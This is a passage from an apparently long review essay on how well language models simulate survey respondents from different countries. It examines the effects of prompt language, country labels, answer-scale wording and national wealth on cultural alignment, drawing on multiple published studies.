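*Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025) examined what models recommend to people seeking computing jobs in ten African countries, and found Western assumptions about language, professional networks and credentials. For Morocco, for example, Gemini called French and Arabic essential, and ChatGPT-4 described the country as bilingual in them. Both remarks left out the Amazigh (Berber) languages, which the 2011 constitution recognises. The omission may matter less to a job-seeker, since the study also cites research on the gap between official recognition and actual use. But it shows that naming a country in a prompt does not guarantee that a model will describe its institutions accurately.

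### A test for skills mismatch

None of this work covers skills mismatch itself. Wang and Suresh's topics include compulsory education, student aid and unemployment insurance, but not vocational training. No other known test examines which institutions models assume by default in this area.

One half would use open questions. Researchers would write short cases that don't mention a country, such as the bricklayer who drives a van, and ask the models what the problem is and who ought to deal with it. Native speakers would write the English, German, French and Japanese versions. Each version would run once without a country label and then with several different ones. The French version, for example, could be labelled France, Belgium, Switzerland or Senegal, which would separate the effect of the language from that of the country. Coders who don't know which model wrote an answer would record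 the institutions it mentions, their country, and the kind of gap it treats as the mismatch. If the label is Switzerland, an answer that sends the driver to a French employment office would count as an error.

In the other half, simulated workers from the countries in the OECD survey would answer its questions about required qualifications and skills, and state their occupation and field of study. They would also answer one vague question about how serious skills mismatch is in their country. Correlating answers to the vague question with each of the OECD's measures across countries would indicate which meaning of mismatch, if any, the model's answers reflect. Japan would be the most informative case because the survey puts it near the top for over-qualification and at the bottom for over-skilling. A model with only a general notion of mismatch would place Japan high on every measure or low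 on all of them.

A model might answer correctly about Japan because it learned these percentages in training, since the OECD has published them. Researchers could guard against this by using figures they compute from the survey data themselves, such as the share of over-qualified workers in each country who also say their skills fall short. They would also have to ask real workers the open questions. Otherwise, if the simulated Germans talked about certificates and the simulated French about social decline, nobody could tell whether the model had made a mistake or had correctly reproduced a difference in what the words mean.

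## How the language of the prompt changes the answer

A researcher can ask the simulated Polish factory worker about her country's schools in Polish or in English. Her age, job and country stay the same, so one would expect the same answer. Silicon sampling writes the probability of an answer V given a backstory B as P(V | B). Since the model's answer can also depend on the prompt language L, the full expression is P(V | B, L). If changing L changes the answer while B stays fixed, the model is treating a Polish sentence and its English translation as evidence about different people.

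Some researchers ask a model a question in German, Turkish and Japanese without naming a country, and treat the answers as representing Germany, Turkey and Japan. This works only if changing the language shifts the answers in the same direction as the real differences between the countries, and mostly it doesn't.

### Why two languages can give two answers

The most direct explanation is that different people wrote the text in each language. A model trained on Chinese newspapers and forums learns which statements usually follow others in Chinese, and a Chinese prompt makes those continuations more likely. The best evidence concerns politics. A study in *Nature*, which Osmonbekov (2026) described in *Fortune*, found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. Researchers also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave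 answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. State media is probably an unusually clear case because it repeats a consistent line, largely in one language. It is much less certain whether ordinary Dutch or Turkish text carries a national attitude to leisure or vocational training in the same way.

Early multilingual models came fairly close to having a separate stock of facts and attitudes for each language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) reviews a study in which multilingual BERT, a model that fills in missing words, was more likely to answer with information from a particular culture when the question was in that culture's language.

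Newer models seem to share more between languages. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal mechanisms that several models use to fit an answer to a particular place, and found that the same mechanisms operate across languages and tasks. It used steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state to push its output in a chosen direction. A single vector for local answers also worked in other languages. This suggests that a model's knowledge of Turkey is available in English as well as in Turkish, and that the prompt language is only one of several cues that can prompt the model to use it. However, attitudes in survey answers may not work the same way as knowledge of local facts.

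Another proposed mechanism is a pull towards English, the main language in the training data of most leading models. One study that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté review describes English as functioning like GPT-3.5's native language, because using other languages could lower its performance even on tasks that don't depend on language. Another suggests that models may represent other cultures' values in English, and therefore from an outsider's perspective. Both studies observed what the models wrote, not how they computed it, so it remains a conjecture that a model asked in Hindi about the importance of religion works out its answer partly through English.

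The effect of post-training is also a matter of conjecture. Developers do much of it in a few languages, and the attitudes in the training examples could carry over to all the others. Llama 3.1's results count against a simple version of this idea. Meta had officially fine-tuned the model for only four of the eleven languages that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested: English, German, Hindi and Portuguese. Yet its answers matched the values of people in the Netherlands and Japan much better than those of people in India and Brazil.

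Translation is the easiest mechanism to explain and demonstrate. The English version of the World Values Survey includes a question on whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. Translated back, the official German version refers to intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version to sex outside a formal (marital) relationship. Both are narrower than the English, though Rigouts Terryn and Bulté don't call them bad translations. A person with stable opinions could easily answer each of the three versions differently, and so could a model with no cultural leanings.

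### Chinese and English prompts

In the best-known experiment on prompt language, *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT a large set of measures from cultural psychology in Chinese and English. Some measured social orientation, which is independent if individual goals come first and interdependent if relationships and the group do. Others measured cognitive style. If a colleague arrives late, an analytic thinker tends to attribute it to her character, and a holistic thinker to her circumstances. GPT's answers were more interdependent and holistic in Chinese than in English. According to MIT Sloan, where Lu teaches, ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same pattern.

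Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, accept that these results are statistically robust but doubt that they generalise. They object that the original study tested only two models, with 4 to 12 questions per task. They ran four main experiments, each with 30 to 60 items, on four Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-30B) and four American ones (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4). No experiment showed an overall effect of language. Three models were sensitive to language in the experiment on how people explain behaviour, but no model was in the experiment on logical arguments.

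The disagreement between Sun and Wang and Lu and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Sun and Wang tested eight models in four experiments and found significant differences in seven of the 32 comparisons, where one or two would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. So language probably did affect some models on some tasks, but not in a pattern that held across tasks. Sun and Wang also changed the procedure in ways that could weaken the effect. They wrote new test items, because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs, and required the models to give reasons. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they instructed the model to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages, and this country label could easily mask any effect of the language itself.

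The effect also seems to depend on the version of the model, so a result for one GPT model may not hold for the next. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compared several models with survey responses from the United States and China. Changing the prompt language and naming the country brought the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 acceptably close to the responses from either country. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed close to the American responses, and neither prompting in Chinese nor naming China brought them near the Chinese ones, even though DeepSeek is a Chinese developer.

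Political questions show language effects more regularly. PsyPost reports on a study in which the same model often had a different ideological leaning in Chinese than in English. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite a 2024 study in which Chinese prompts produced more favourable descriptions of political figures who support Chinese values. Both results fit the explanation that language effects come from the training text. Running a simulated survey in only one language is therefore riskier for questions about trade unions or the ruling party than for questions about commuting.

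### Ten models in eleven languages

Comparing answers in only two languages can't establish whether a language effect resembles a real difference between countries, since any change between Chinese and English answers is either in the right direction or the wrong one. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté ran a better test, asking ten models 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from the Hofstede Values Survey Module, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism. They asked the questions in Arabic, Brazilian Portuguese, Chinese, Dutch, English, Farsi, German, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Turkish. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024 or earlier.

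Each language represented one country, except Arabic, which represented Egypt in one survey and the Arab countries together in the other. The main analysis compared local-language prompts that asked for an answer from the perspective of "a human", local-language prompts that named a nationality, and English prompts that named a nationality. The table gives the average between-country correlation with the human surveys.

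| Prompt | World Values Survey | Hofstede scores |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language and country | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English and country | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Prompting in a country's language without naming the country gives answers that match the surveys only weakly. More surprisingly, when the prompt does name the country, the answers match the surveys better in English than in the country's own language. The difference between the last two rows shows that the local language still affects the answers when the prompt names the country.

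In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's tests, answers to World Values Survey questions with no country named differed between languages several times more than chance would produce. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they ran every prompt twelve times with varying settings. The standard deviation of the answers to one prompt was on average 10% of their mean. Between languages, it was 16%. The second figure compares averages of up to twelve runs, which would differ by only about 10% / √12, or 3%, if the language had no effect. The language effect was also nearly as large as the effect of naming different countries in English, which was 18%.

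So the language of the prompt changes the answers a good deal, but mostly not in the direction of the human differences. A rough calculation shows that this is enough to explain the correlations in the table. If the local language adds variation unrelated to the surveys, the correlation should shrink in proportion to the increase in spread. For the World Values Survey, the spread between countries rose from 18% to 20% when the prompts switched from English to the local language, which predicts a correlation of 0.44 × 18/20, or about 0.40. The actual figure was 0.38. For the Hofstede questions, the spread rose from 15% to 24%, which predicts about 0.33, and the actual figure was 0.28. The agreement is only approximate because the two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same items, but it suggests that the local language mainly adds noise to the effect of the country label.

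The correlation from language alone varied widely between questions. It was 0.55 on the importance of religion and 0.62 on casual sex. Countries differ a lot on these questions, which makes the pattern easier to reproduce. Translation may also have contributed to the casual-sex result, because the Germans in the survey had answered the same narrow wording that the models received. On whether it is important to know about science in daily life, the models' answers varied almost twice as much between languages as people's answers do between countries, and the correlation was slightly negative. People in different countries disagree strongly about abortion, but the models gave nearly the same answer in every language.

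Prompting in a country's language doesn't reliably bring a model's answers as a whole closer to those of people there. Across 23 questions, answers to Arabic prompts correlated at 0.26 with Egypt's survey averages and at 0.69 with Germany's. For Hindi prompts, the correlations were 0.25 with India and 0.67 with Germany. Answers to Russian prompts matched Russian respondents slightly less well than answers to prompts in the other languages did. People in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and, to a lesser extent, Japan have similar value profiles in the survey, and the models' answers were closest to this group in almost every language. "A pull towards English" is therefore an imprecise description, because English isn't the main language in three of these four countries.

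### What else changes with the language

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used one wording of each question per language, so their language effect still includes the effect of translation. A researcher could separate the two by writing several paraphrases of each question in each language. If answers to five English wordings differ from one another as much as answers to the English and Turkish versions do, there is no reason to attribute the difference to Turkish itself. Earlier studies disagree about how large this problem is. One found that paraphrasing changes models' answers, and another found that larger models are fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics.

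A model can also answer more often in some languages than in others. Asked to reply as a human, GPT-4 gave a usable answer to 91% of the English prompts but only 36% of those in Farsi. For GPT-3.5, the share was 68% in English and 38% in Russian. Average answers can then differ between languages only because different questions or runs are missing. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen answered almost everything, so this may be a smaller problem with later models, but the share of usable answers is easy to report.

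A model can also switch between answering as a person and answering as a machine. Without an instruction to answer from a human perspective, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not important at all, on the grounds that an AI needs no leisure. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté dropped prompts without this instruction from their main analysis, and they note that most earlier studies had used such prompts. If a model answered as a machine more often in one language than in another, the difference in its answers would look cultural.

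### Simulated populations in their own languages

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science*, come to a more favourable conclusion about local languages. They built a simulated social network in which each agent is a language model with a persona from the World Values Survey. The agents write posts, read posts that a recommendation system selects for them, and vote on a survey question over 20 rounds. For 21 countries where English is not the main language, Zhang and colleagues ran the simulation once in English and once in the country's language, then measured the typical gap between each answer's share of the simulated votes and its share in the real survey.

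In 13 of the 21 countries, prompts in the local language gave a smaller error than prompts in English. The error fell most, by up to 0.18, with languages such as Ukrainian, Thai, Arabic and Bengali. Where English did better, the difference was at most 0.11, and the country was almost always Spanish-speaking. Zhang and colleagues conclude that local languages bring out cultural perspectives that English suppresses, and that Spanish gains little because models treat it much like English.

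All of these results come from one question, which asks whether trade with other countries raises wages, lowers them or makes no difference. If the local language had an even chance of doing better in each country, it would do better in at least 13 of 21 countries about 19% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The models were also inaccurate to begin with. Splitting the simulated votes equally among the three answers, whatever the country, gives an error of at most √(2/9), or about 0.471, and reaches that only if everyone in the real survey gave the same answer. GPT-4o-mini, which Zhang and colleagues used for 17 of the 21 countries, had an error of 0.472 for Peru and 0.455 for Argentina in a separate test with the same question.

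When a model's votes are that lopsided, almost anything that evens them out will reduce the error. This could also explain the gains in Thai or Bengali. The model's answers may be less certain in a language with less training text, which would spread its votes more evenly without adding any information about Thailand or Bangladesh. In one check, Zhang and colleagues took the recorded votes of another model, Llama 4 Maverick, for South Korea, Brazil and Peru and flattened them with a formula that contains no information about any country. The error fell from 0.142 to 0.072.

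This explanation is a guess too, but it would be easy to test. If the local language contributes knowledge, it should improve the between-country correlation as well as reduce the error, and on more than one question. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté measured the correlation on many questions and found that adding the local language to a country label made it worse. Their evidence is broader, so for now it should count for more.

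### A language is not a country

Using a language to represent a country fails most obviously when several countries share it. A Spanish prompt that names no country is the same whether the researcher has Spain, Mexico or Peru in mind. Any difference between the three simulated averages would be due to chance, and with enough runs the spread ratio between them would be zero. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who live with different clinical norms and resources.

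Zhang and colleagues tried to hold the language fixed and vary only the country. They simulated Argentina, Bolivia and Peru, all in Spanish, and converted the agents' posts into vectors, so that posts with similar content lie close together. On the trade question, the average Argentine post was 0.080 from the average Peruvian post, and the average Bolivian post was 0.071 from it. When Argentines and Bolivians talked to each other, the average of their posts was 0.050 from the Peruvian average. They interpret this as a composition of cultures, because Peru's population has both European and Indigenous ancestry.

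Geometry explains much of that result. The midpoint between two points is usually closer to a third point than either of them is. If Argentina and Bolivia were about as far from each other as each is from Peru, their midpoint would be roughly a quarter closer to Peru, at about 0.057. The same would be true of any three countries spaced this way. The remaining difference is small and could come from the conversation making the posts more alike. The experiment does show that posts differ between countries that share a language, but the differences could be as simple as the agents mentioning Bolivian or Argentine workers, which the question prompts them to do.

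Countries with several languages pose a problem because a model answers differently in each language. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used Hindi for India, although many Indians have another first language. Zhang and colleagues also used one language per country. Both teams acknowledge simplifications of this kind, which are hard to avoid when a study covers dozens of countries. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale caution more generally in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model that can communicate in a language may not represent the culture appropriately.

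There seems to be no direct test of a country with several languages. Switzerland would suit one, because its German, French and Italian speakers live under the same federal institutions and surveys can report their answers separately. A researcher could ask a model to answer as a Swiss person in each language, then compare the differences between languages with those among real Swiss respondents. If the simulated French speakers' answers were much closer to answers from France than those of real French-speaking Swiss are, the prompt language would have moved the answers toward the wrong country. It could also bring in the wrong country's institutions, since it strongly shifted institutions in Wang and Suresh's test.

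### When answers should agree

A difference in answers between languages isn't always a fault. Bui and colleagues describe two camps in research on medical questions, one of which treats a correct answer as correct in every language and counts any difference as an error. In one study they cite, GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave more stigmatising answers about mental illness in Chinese than in English and underestimated the severity of depression. Such differences seem unlikely to benefit Chinese-speaking patients.

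The other camp argues that good medical advice depends partly on where the patient lives. The American osteoporosis guideline estimates fracture risk from about ten variables, while the guideline for German-speaking countries uses about fifty more. Bui and colleagues also cite a chatbot that advised Indian women on reproductive health. A benchmark with Western standards marked down the chatbot's dietary advice for not matching a list of fish sold in the United States, and rejected its breastfeeding advice for leaving out American federal law.

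Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals and researchers in Germany, Spain and the United States. They were 170 medical professionals, 121 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who study how computers handle language, and 57 anthropologists. Respondents chose between two positions: language should not influence the answer to a medical question, or the answer should reflect the prevailing medical approaches in the culture of the language used.

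Only about 19% of the anthropologists preferred consistency, with similar figures in all three countries. Averaged over the countries, 61% of the NLP researchers and 54% of the medical professionals preferred it. Support among the medical professionals was 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States, and the difference between Germany and the United States was statistically significant. Bui and colleagues suggest that American medicine pays more attention to cultural differences. They show that the three countries rank in the same order by share of medical publications on culture as by support for adaptation, but this is weak evidence because it covers only three countries.

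The wording of the choice limits what one can conclude from the split. The position in favour of adaptation ties the medical approach to the language of the question, which assumes that a language identifies a culture. A doctor might think advice should follow the guidelines of the country where the patient lives, whatever language the patient writes in. A German retiree in Spain, for example, needs to know which screening the Spanish health service offers, whether she asks in German or Spanish. The choice does not include this view, though it is probably the most defensible one for questions about services and guidelines. For questions about how a drug works, neither language nor country should change the substance of the answer. The case for adapting to the language itself is strongest for how an answer is phrased.

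Bui and colleagues then gave simulated stakeholders the same choice, using 11 open models that included Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each persona combined one of the professions with one of the countries. Simulated support for consistency was 16% among anthropologists, close to the real figure. But it was 80% among NLP researchers and 84% among medical professionals, far above the real figures, and the differences between countries disappeared.

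The prompt language had a larger effect than the country. Support for consistency among the medical personas was 84% in English, 79% in Spanish and 69% in German. Among real medical professionals, support was highest in Germany and lowest in the United States. A researcher who surveyed simulated doctors in each country's own language would have found support 15 percentage points higher among Americans than among Germans, the reverse of the real ranking.

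The rule is simpler for a simulated stakeholder than for medical advice. The Polish factory worker is the same person in both languages, so once the persona states her country and first language, P(V | B, L) should no longer depend on the prompt language L. In a country such as Switzerland, French and German speakers may well hold different views, but the first language then belongs in the persona, so that the researcher can vary it separately from the prompt language. If the two versions of a prompt still produce different answers, at least one answer is wrong, and both could be wrong even if they agree.

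## What naming a country in the prompt does

A country label can be as short as "You live in Poland". Anything the model has learned about Poland, from survey reports to travel writing, can then affect its answer. Researchers who simulate many countries usually rely on a label like this alone to produce the differences between countries. To measure the label's effect, they have to compare these answers with the model's cultural default, the answers it gives without a label.

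### The cultural default

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put 2,556 questions from two international surveys to a model that Anthropic had trained as an assistant. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers could still differ widely from theirs. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, 41% of Americans chose the economy, while the model gave that answer a probability of just over 1%.

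Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. By their overall measure, the answers became more similar to those of the country named, but some moved too far. About 31% of Russians, and about as many Americans, say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model's figure was 0.8% by default and 73.9% when the prompt named Russia. Its explanation referred to traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. In the survey, 42% of Russians called such sex morally acceptable, although people often write about Russia in the terms the model used.

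Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested the label on 107 countries and territories with five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They used ten questions that political scientists combine into a cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and environmental protection. Each country is a point on the map, and so is each set of simulated answers, so the distance between two points measures how badly they match. These are some of the distances for GPT-4o:

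| | Without a country label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country in the prompt moved GPT-4o's answers closer to those of 71% of the countries and further from those of the rest. Without a country name, its answers happened to be very close to Finland's, but not because of any information about Finland. When the prompt named Finland, the answers reflected what the model associates with Finns, and the error was larger than the average for all countries. A close match without a country name is therefore not evidence that a model can simulate that country.

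*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming the country also helps open models on average, but that some countries remain badly matched. Ten questions are a narrow basis for a map of the world's cultures, though, and *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found complete data for only 88 countries when it rebuilt the map.

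A model's default answers, given when the prompt names no country, look more American when compared with the model's own estimates for each country. For *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how appropriate people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. They also asked about the same scenarios without naming a society. In three of the models, these default ratings were closest to the model's estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's default ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second.

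The defaults were not especially close to what real Americans said. Americans ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in how well their surveyed ratings matched a model's default. So a prompt that names no country tends to produce the model's picture of an American, which can differ a good deal from what real Americans say. This is compatible with the results of Tao and colleagues, who compared the default only with real survey answers and asked older models about broad values.

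### One country name and twenty facts

Wang's simulation of the European Social Survey measures most clearly what naming the country contributes. Wang added groups of facts to a very short persona, or removed them from the full one, and kept the respondents and questions the same. The table gives the median correlation across the 42 questions for Qwen 2.5-7B.

| Contents of the persona | Between-country correlation |
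|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts, including country | 0.44 |

The country's name accounts for almost all of the correlation. Further details brought no consistent gain, and facts about politics and social position lowered the correlation somewhat when Wang added them to the short persona. Among the facts about social position, household income caused most of the drop. With income added, the model ranked countries worse even on questions about money. Two identical runs typically differed by 0.06 on a single question, so the smaller changes mean little.

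Wang concludes that the label works as a "country-level assumption", a single expectation attached to a country's name that the model doesn't revise when given details about the respondent. A model that weighed each fact by how informative it is should not get worse when it receives more informative facts. The argument is reasonable, but Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B are small models and may just handle long personas poorly. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a large model.

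In another test, Wang gave every persona the wrong country but kept all other details the same. The Polish factory worker might now live in Portugal, with the same schooling and household. If those details produced the differences between countries, her answers would stay the same. If the country label alone produced them, her answers should fit Portugal about as well as they had fitted Poland.

Wrong country labels affected the model's answers but did not simply switch them to those of the named country. On questions whose scale runs in the usual direction, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right label, 0.40 with no label and 0.34 with the wrong one. The correlation with the wrongly named countries was hardly any higher than 0.34. The difference between a wrong label and no label was small, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero. The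 wrong label probably didn't have more influence because the other personal details still hinted at the real country. When Wang trained a simple classifier on personas without the country sentence, it identified the country correctly 29% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. Simulations of migrants could have the same problem, since their label and personal details may point to different countries.

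### Rankings that came out backwards

On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen ranked the countries the wrong way round. The worst result, a correlation of −0.82, was on the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. If Qwen had no information about how the countries differ, the correlation would be near zero. Instead, its answers separated tolerant countries from less tolerant ones quite well, but in the wrong direction.

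The answer scale explains most of the reversed rankings. On this question, the survey uses 1 for strong agreement and 5 for strong disagreement. Human respondents see a card that says so, but Wang's prompt gave only the range from 1 to 5. If a model treats 5 as strong agreement, it gives tolerant countries high numbers, which mean intolerance in the survey. In the equation for a survey answer, x = τ + λη + ε, the loading λ then has opposite signs for the model and for people. Thirteen of the questions had a backward scale like this, and 10 of the 11 reversed rankings were on those questions.

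Wang tested this explanation by repeating 22 questions with the two ends of the scale named in words. When the scale showed only numbers, the country label had improved the ranking on ordinary questions and worsened it on backward ones. With the ends named, the label improved the ranking on all the ordinary questions and on 8 of the 10 backward ones in the main comparison. The median correlation for the full persona rose from 0.32 to 0.65 on the 22 questions. The gain was this large partly because more than half of them had backward scales. Llama 3.1-8B showed the same effect.

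A researcher who had looked only at the bare-number results might have concluded that Qwen has no knowledge of European attitudes to homosexuality, or has them backwards. The correlation pooled over all the questions would not have revealed the problem, since it was high despite the eleven reversed rankings. Published tests also differ in how they present the answer scale, so some of their disagreements about models' knowledge may be due to format. There is little excuse for leaving out verbal labels for the scale, since adding them takes only a few words per question.

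Naming both ends of a scale fixes the direction of a ranking but doesn't make the ranking accurate. Eriksson and colleagues named both ends of their scale from the start, and they also tried a scale from 0 to 100 and a more direct question. The correlations still stayed low, and the simulated societies were still too similar to one another.

### Differences between countries that come out too small

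Eriksson and colleagues compared the models with a survey of 25,422 people, who rated 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. They asked the models to estimate the average rating that people from a given society would give, rather than to adopt a persona. This tests knowledge of the society more directly than role-play does. The table gives averages over the 150 scenarios.

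| | Between-country spread ratio | Between-country correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

In all four models' answers, the differences between societies were less than half as large as in the survey. The answers also matched the survey only weakly on which societies accept a behaviour more. Correcting for sampling error in the survey averages raised the ratios of model differences to survey differences to between 0.47 and 0.54. Correcting for both sampling error and variation between model runs raised the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40. GPT-5.4 did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5, although the comparison is not quite fair because only GPT-5 reasoned before each answer.

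A general habit of avoiding extreme numbers can't explain the compression. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings over the scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did. They also ordered the scenarios well, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.87. The models' ratings reflected how acceptable behaviour differs between settings, such as a party and a funeral, but not how it differs between countries, such as Algeria and Japan.

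Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The survey also asked what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would object to. The more often people answered that it was vulgar, the better the models ranked the societies, even after Eriksson and colleagues allowed for how much societies differ on each scenario. They suggest that people write more explicitly about how societies differ over behaviours seen as vulgar. A guidebook may well warn visitors about kissing in public, but is very unlikely to compare how acceptable it is to read a newspaper in different countries.

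Most of the survey's respondents were students, and the samples did not represent whole populations. When Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students specifically and compared its estimates with students' answers, the average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30, so a mismatch between students and the general public is unlikely to be the main reason for the low correlation.

Models also understate differences between countries when they simulate individuals. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey. They gave four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) each person's country, income, health, values and other circumstances, and asked them to predict life satisfaction from 0 to 10. With personal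 circumstances controlled for in a regression, real life satisfaction in other countries differed from that in the United States by between −2.1 and +1.0 points. The simulated differences were mostly between −0.5 and +0.5, and for Llama between −0.2 and +0.2. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models predicted no such advantage, and sometimes a disadvantage.

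Some compression is reasonable in an estimate. A forecaster who knows little about a country should stay near the overall average. Suppose the estimates for all countries have the right average, a correlation r with the true values and a spread ratio k. Their mean squared error, as a share of the true variance between countries, is then

1 + k² − 2kr

Guessing the same value for every country means k = 0 and gives an error of 1. The error is smallest when k = r. GPT-5's correlation is 0.27, so its best spread ratio would also be 0.27, and its actual ratio of 0.49 is too large. Its error is about 0.98, hardly better than guessing the same value for every country. The error is about 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are rough because they use averages over 150 scenarios, and the models do much better on kissing and flirting.

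In Wang's simulation of Europeans, by contrast, Qwen made countries more alike than its ability to rank them justified. With all 20 facts in the persona, its median correlation was 0.44 and its spread ratio was 0.28. Its answers were also too high on average in all 30 countries, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. Together, these errors lowered the median of Lin's concordance coefficient to 0.036.

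### Richer countries and better matches

Several studies find that models simulate people in rich countries more accurately. An early one, *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation* (Qu and Wang, 2024), compared GPT-3.5's answers with surveys in six countries and found the best match for the United States. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used models to simulate individual respondents from more than 30 countries. Most models chose the respondent's actual answer 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 22% for random guessing, and they were generally less accurate for Africans than for Europeans and North Americans.

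Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, studied how unequal models' accuracy is across countries. They simulated groups defined by country and two other traits, such as age and education, in 59 countries with nine open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions of answers. Inequality was the standard deviation of countries' accuracy divided by its mean, so a lower figure means more equal accuracy. GLM-4-9B was the most accurate model, with a mean accuracy of 0.739 and an inequality of 0.049. ChatGLM3-6B had the lowest inequality, at 0.029. For most models, accuracy rose with a country's income, internet use and quality of government.

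GLM-4-9B simulated Iraqis poorly. Over 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans trust their family completely, but the model put the figure at about 40% for both countries. On more than half of the questions, its simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than real Iraqis.

A model can match people in rich countries better without knowing more about them. If it ignored the country label and gave its default answers everywhere, it would still score well wherever people happen to agree with those answers, which is mostly in rich Western countries. GPT-4o, for example, matched Finns almost perfectly when the prompt named no country, but less closely when it named Finland. Models may still know more about rich countries, given how much of their training text comes from there, but a fairer test is how much naming each country improves on the default answers.

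Eriksson and colleagues found a related problem. After they removed the average difference between how acceptable each society and the models rated behaviour, the remaining error fell as human development rose, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77. However, ratings in more developed societies were also closer to the worldwide pattern and varied more across scenarios. Both make a society easier to match, regardless of what a model has learned about it, the second because the models' own ratings varied too much. Adjusting for both removed most of the link between error and development, and all of it in some models. But development and the variation in ratings are closely related, so the adjustment can't fully separate their effects.

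The study also measured how well the models recovered what is distinctive about each society. If people in a society rate a scenario one point above the world average, a perfect model's estimate for that society would also be one point above its average estimate across societies. By this measure, the models did no better on Western societies, where they recovered 0.18 to 0.29 of a point, than on African ones (0.18 to 0.33) or Asian ones (0.26 to 0.44).

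The well-being study has stronger evidence that models are missing something about poorer countries. Life satisfaction rises more with income in less developed countries than in rich ones, but all four models predicted nearly the same rise in both. They also overestimated life satisfaction in several African countries. Once personal circumstances were taken into account, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya level with or above the United States. Pataranutaporn and colleagues then told the model that average life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan countries than elsewhere, a pattern its estimates had not reflected even though the prompt named the country. Its estimates for all four countries fell closer to the true values but remained too high, and its estimates for Latin America also changed.

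### Adding the local language

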